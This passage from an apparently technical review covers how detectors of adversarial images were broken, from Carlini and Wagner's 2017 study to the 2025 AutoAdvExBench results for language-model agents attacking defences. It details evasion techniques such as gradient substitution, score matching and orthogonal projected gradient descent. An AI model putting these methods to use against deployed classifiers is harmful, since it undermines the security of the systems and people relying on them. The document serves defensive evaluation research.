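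The later stages might detect adversarial examples better than the first, since Li and Li's single-layer accuracy on AlexNet rose steadily with depth, but Carlini and Wagner give no separate rates for later stages. They also describe each stage as an SVM on the PCA of one layer and do not mention the minimum, maximum and percentiles, or the statistics that Li and Li carried forward from earlier layers. If the experiment left these out, it tested a weaker detector than the original.

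### The blur

Carlini and Wagner describe the blur as Li and Li's second detection method, but Li and Li proposed it as a way to recover the correct label after detection. Carlini and Wagner's test checked whether the network still misclassified an adversarial image after a 3 × 3 average blur, so it measured recovery.

The blur worked well against a zero-knowledge attacker. After blurring, the network correctly classified 80% of the low-confidence examples, whose average distance from the originals was 2.05 on MNIST. This is broadly in line with Li and Li's 73.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. A low-confidence example is only just misclassified, so weakening the adversarial change slightly can be enough to restore the correct classification.

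High-confidence examples could survive the blur, but only with three times the distortion, about 6 instead of 2.05. Carlini and Wagner write that people begin to notice the changes to a digit at 3.81, so an attacker who did not know about the blur would have had trouble hiding the changes, at least on MNIST.

An attacker who knows about the blur can get around it. A 3 × 3 average is a convolution whose nine weights all equal 1/9, so blurring the image first is the same as adding a convolutional layer to the start of the network. Carlini and Wagner defined the combined network as $F'(x) = F(\text{blur}(x))$ and ran the C&W attack on it. The average distance to an adversarial example did not increase. Presumably the attack produced smoother changes that the average hardly affects, rather than changes that cancel within a 3 × 3 block, such as a checkerboard.

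This result is a problem for Li and Li's combination of detection and recovery, because the attacker may not have to evade the detector. If the detector flags an image made to fool the blurred network, the system blurs the image and returns the wrong label. But if the detector misses it, the original network labels the unblurred image and may get it right. The attacker could cover both cases by adding a penalty for each network and searching for an image that fools both, although Carlini and Wagner did not try this. A system that declines to answer whenever the detector flags an image avoids the problem, but the attacker must then evade the cascade, and the study does not include that adaptive attack.

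## What the case taught about evaluating detectors, 2017 to 2026

Carlini and Wagner ended their study with five recommendations for anyone who proposes a defense: test it with strong attacks, attack it with full knowledge of how it works, report both error rates, evaluate it on more than MNIST, and release the code. Li and Li's paper follows some of this advice. Carlini and Wagner admitted that much of it might seem obvious, but found that most of the papers they examined followed none of it.

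### Li and Li's paper against the five recommendations

The warning about weak attacks concerns quick methods such as the fast gradient sign method, because most detectors that catch these attacks miss stronger ones. Li and Li used two stronger, iterative attacks, L-BFGS and (in their supplement) DeepFool, but they did not try the C&W attack, which had been public since 2016.

The biggest gap is that Li and Li report no attack on their own detector. They had considered an informed attacker when they abandoned their earlier classifier, which used the last PCA directions, but for the cascade they gave an argument about gradients instead of an experiment.

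Carlini and Wagner ask for at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably a full ROC curve. Li and Li's text mostly gives accuracies and AUCs, but they also published ROC curves. Carlini and Wagner's own result for the whole cascade does not meet this standard, because the final version omits its true positive rates.

Li and Li also deserve credit for using ImageNet, which is far more varied than MNIST. Carlini and Wagner considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for 2017 but expected that better defenses might need to be tested on ImageNet.

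Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because the researchers who proposed them had not released code, even when asked. They do not name the seven, but Li and Li's paper appears to give no link to code. With a public implementation, other researchers could have seen which rule the cascade follows before they tested it.

### How the other eight methods failed

The table summarizes Carlini and Wagner's results for the eight methods other than Li and Li's. Without a defense, the C&W attack needed an average change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, so the last column shows how much harder each method made the attack.

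| Method | C&W attack, attacker unaware of the detector | Attack designed against the method |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" category | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Average change 2.26 on MNIST |
| Second network that reads the image | Catches 98% on MNIST | 2.31 on MNIST |
| Second network that reads inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| PCA of the pixels | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evades the detector on MNIST |
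| Classifier that sees only leading PCA directions | No separate result | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Statistical test on groups of images | Misses groups of 100 digits and of 10,000 photographs | None needed |
| Density estimate on the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | 3.81 on MNIST |
| Dropout randomization | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 3.68 on MNIST, 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |

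Hendrycks and Gimpel's PCA detector shows the danger of relying on MNIST, because it depended on the blank borders around the digits. The last 74 of the 784 PCA directions consist mainly of border pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. Almost any change to the border therefore stands out, but only because of how the dataset was put together. An attacker can avoid detection by changing the image only along the leading directions. So the failure of Hendrycks and Gimpel's own adaptive attack on digits was poor evidence that the detector was secure.

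Dropout randomization failed less completely. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network, so the same image gives slightly different probabilities $F_r(x)$ on each run $r$. The detector runs the network $L$ times (30 in this test) and adds up the variances of the outputs:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|^2 - \Big\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\|^2$$

The detector flags an image if $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Carlini and Wagner first treated "adversarial" as an eleventh category, with a score that rose with $U(x)$, and ran their usual attack on the combined system. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. They traced the problem to the probabilities in $U(x)$, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single constant $c$ balanced the terms of the attack.

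Their second attempt did not use $U(x)$ at all. They fixed the random choices to get $K$ ordinary networks, with raw scores $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$, and looked for an image that all of them would give the wrong label $t$:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

The attack makes every version of the network agree, which keeps the variance small, so the detector accepts the image. It succeeded 98% of the time. Carlini and Wagner still called dropout the only method they had not completely broken, because it forced attackers to make much larger changes to the image, although people could not see those changes on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector resists informed attackers.

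### Do Li and Li's statistics block gradients?

In the October 2017 version of their paper, Li and Li added that their classifier is "non-subdifferentiable" and therefore hard to attack through its gradient. A subgradient extends the idea of slope to corners. The function $|t|$ has a corner at zero, and the slope of any line that passes through that corner and never rises above the function is a subgradient. No such line exists for $-|t|$ at zero. The minimum of $t$ and $-t$ equals $-|t|$, so a detector that uses minimums can lack subgradients at some points.

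An attacker only needs a slope at the points the search actually visits, and these are almost never corners. Let $z_{jk}$ be the response of filter $k$ at position $j$, and suppose that the filter responds most strongly at position $j^*$. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_{jk}} \max_i z_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = j^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The same formula holds for the minimum, with $j^*$ as the position of the weakest response, and for a percentile, with $j^*$ as the position at the relevant rank. If five positions respond with 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9, raising the 9 to 9.1 raises the maximum by 0.1, and raising the 4 to 4.1 raises the median by 0.1. A percentile that falls between two ranks splits its slope between two positions. The slope is undefined only if responses tie.

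The PCA statistic $x_k$ averages absolute values, and its gradient is equally simple:

$$\frac{\partial x_k}{\partial z_j} = \frac{1}{n\,s_k}\,\text{sign}\big(w_k^\top(z_j-e)\big)\,w_k$$

The gradient of the statistics exists unless a coefficient is exactly zero. A linear SVM's score is a weighted sum of the statistics, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of their gradients. The attacker can use this score instead of the final yes-or-no decision, which has a flat slope. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer, then carries the result back to the pixels.

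VGG-16 itself has the same kinds of corners. Its five max-pooling layers keep only the largest response in each small block. The network also sets negative responses to zero, which produces a corner with no subgradient when the next layer's weight is negative. The L-BFGS attack follows gradients through these operations and fooled the network every time.

Li and Li's statistics could still slow an attack. The maximum depends on one position out of 50,176 in VGG-16's first layer, so the attacker may have to lower one high response after another. If the detector uses the responses after the network has set negative ones to zero, the minimum and the lower percentiles may often stay at zero and give the attacker no gradient. These formulas prove that an attacker usually has a gradient to follow, but only an experiment could show how much the image would have to change.

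### Why missing gradients are little comfort

Even a detector without usable gradients would not be safe. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine methods from a leading machine learning conference whose authors had claimed robustness to attackers with full knowledge of the method. Seven relied on broken, random or vanishing gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of these completely and one partly.

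Athalye and colleagues dealt with broken gradients mainly by substitution. The attacker runs the real defense forward but computes gradients as if a smooth function of similar shape had replaced the step that breaks them. One defense, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The method's designers had reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with ramps when computing gradients and reduced accuracy to 1%, using changes half as large. Against Li and Li's detector, an attacker could similarly replace the maximum with the average of the largest few responses.

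Several signs suggest that an attack is failing for technical reasons. An attacker who may change an image without limit could replace it altogether, so the attack should eventually succeed every time, and a success rate below 100% means that it needs work. An attack is also suspect if one large gradient step does better than many small ones, or if attackers who cannot see inside the network do better than those who can.

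One of the nine methods detected adversarial examples from the distances between an image and its neighbors. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack, but it failed to evade the detector. Athalye and colleagues evaded it without an adaptive attack, using high-confidence examples made without taking the detector into account.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Researchers took up the call for adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defenses tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The group then chose thirteen recent defenses from major conferences, almost all of which had gone through such a test, and defeated all of them with existing techniques. The earlier tests had often reused an attack that had worked against another defense, or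 optimized a quantity that did not match the attacker's goal.

One of the thirteen was a statistical detector that added random noise to an image and measured how the network's raw scores changed. Its designers assumed that noise would disturb adversarial examples more than natural images, which was true for standard attacks. The C&W attack stops just past the point where the label changes, so noise easily changes the label back. Attacks that continue past that point to raise the network's confidence give the wrong category a suspiciously large lead.

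Tramèr and colleagues avoided both signs by copying a natural image. They picked a photograph $x_t$ from another category and altered $x$ until its raw scores matched, by minimizing

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is the vector of raw scores. The detector's designers had reported catching 71.4% of attacks. It caught 17% of these, and none once the attack also averaged over the random noise.

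An attacker who copies the scores of a natural image would also remove the low raw scores that Li and Li noticed in L-BFGS examples. The same approach can work on inner layers, so an attacker could try to match the layer statistics that their cascade uses.

Another of the thirteen defenses went further than Li and Li by destroying gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest responses in each layer, so that tiny changes to the image made the outputs jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack cut accuracy from a reported 50% to 0.16%, even though the network had also trained on adversarial examples.

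Detectors pose a further difficulty because the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. The usual method, which Carlini and Wagner also recommended, adds the two objectives together. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this can make a detector look stronger than it is. The search may use most of the permitted change to fool the detector by a wide margin while the classifier still gives the right label. The best balance between the objectives is unknown in advance and can shift during the search.

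Their attack works on one objective at a time. If the classifier is still right, the next step targets the classifier; otherwise it targets the detector. To avoid undoing earlier progress, the attack removes the part of each step that would affect the other objective. If $u$ is the gradient for the current objective and $v$ the gradient for the other, it moves along

$$u - \frac{u^\top v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

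which is perpendicular to $v$. For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (0, -1)$, the step becomes $(3, 0)$.

Bryniarski and colleagues used this attack against four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. In each case, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0% and the detector's AUC fell below 50%, worse than guessing. One of the four trained a second classifier on a network's internal activations, much as Li and Li had, but it used the dense layers near the end. Another was built for ImageNet, where the attack took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Large photographs alone therefore do not protect a detector, although Li and Li's statistics might benefit from them more than that detector did.

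### Is detection really easier than classification?

Researchers had turned to detection partly because detecting adversarial examples seemed easier than labeling them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty is smaller than it seems. Suppose a system accepts a natural image $x$ and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr showed how to turn this system into a classifier that never rejects an image and correctly labels every image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$.

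The classifier works as follows when it receives a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts $\hat{x}$, return its label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

The attacker has moved at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$, so $x$ itself lies within the search area and the search cannot come up empty. It may find some other accepted image $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that can be:

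$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

Every accepted image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ has the right label, so the answer is correct. The distance is halved because the search must be able to reach $x$ without going more than $\epsilon$ from it. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

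Nobody could run this classifier because its search is too large. Trying just two values for each of the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet photograph would mean $2^{150{,}528}$ images. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. If that is right, a claim of very strong detection should surprise people as much as a claim of very strong classification at half the distance.

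Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For most, he estimated the claimed robust accuracy by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's ImageNet results implied a robust accuracy of at least 76% for changes of up to 10/255 per pixel value. The corresponding classifier would be 76% accurate at 5/255, where the robust classifier he used for comparison was 30% accurate. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a similar improvement, but none of their designers had claimed one, and most had tested only against fixed attacks.

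Li and Li's detector is not among the 14. The check needs a maximum size for the attacker's change, and the L-BFGS attack doesn't set one.

The theorem does not rule out good detectors. For methods with mathematical guarantees, results for detection and robust classification match closely. On CIFAR-10, one such classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255. The detector could also run efficiently, so a detection option can be useful even if it adds little robustness.

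### Training against the attacker, and automating the attack

Li and Li ended their paper by proposing several rounds of detection and counter-detection as future work. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) uses a similar idea. During training, an attacker repeatedly alters images to fool the detector, and the detector learns from the results. But a detector trained against a weak attack may not resist a stronger one, as Tramèr and colleagues had found with other defenses.

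Good adaptive attacks take expert time, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could build such attacks. An agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images and had to alter the images within a fixed limit. It succeeded if the defense's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

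The benchmark has 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the research code, defeated 11 of the 51. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 18 of the 24 simplified defenses. Most failures on research code came before the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defenses to run in the required form and obtained usable gradients for 22, and its final iterative attack worked on half of those. These results date from March 2025 and don't indicate what the far stronger agents of late 2026 can do.

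Carlini and colleagues also found that releasing code is not enough if nobody maintains it. They identified 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the defenses from only 46 to work. The failures were mostly due to outdated software libraries and missing instructions. Li and Li's detector is not in the benchmark.
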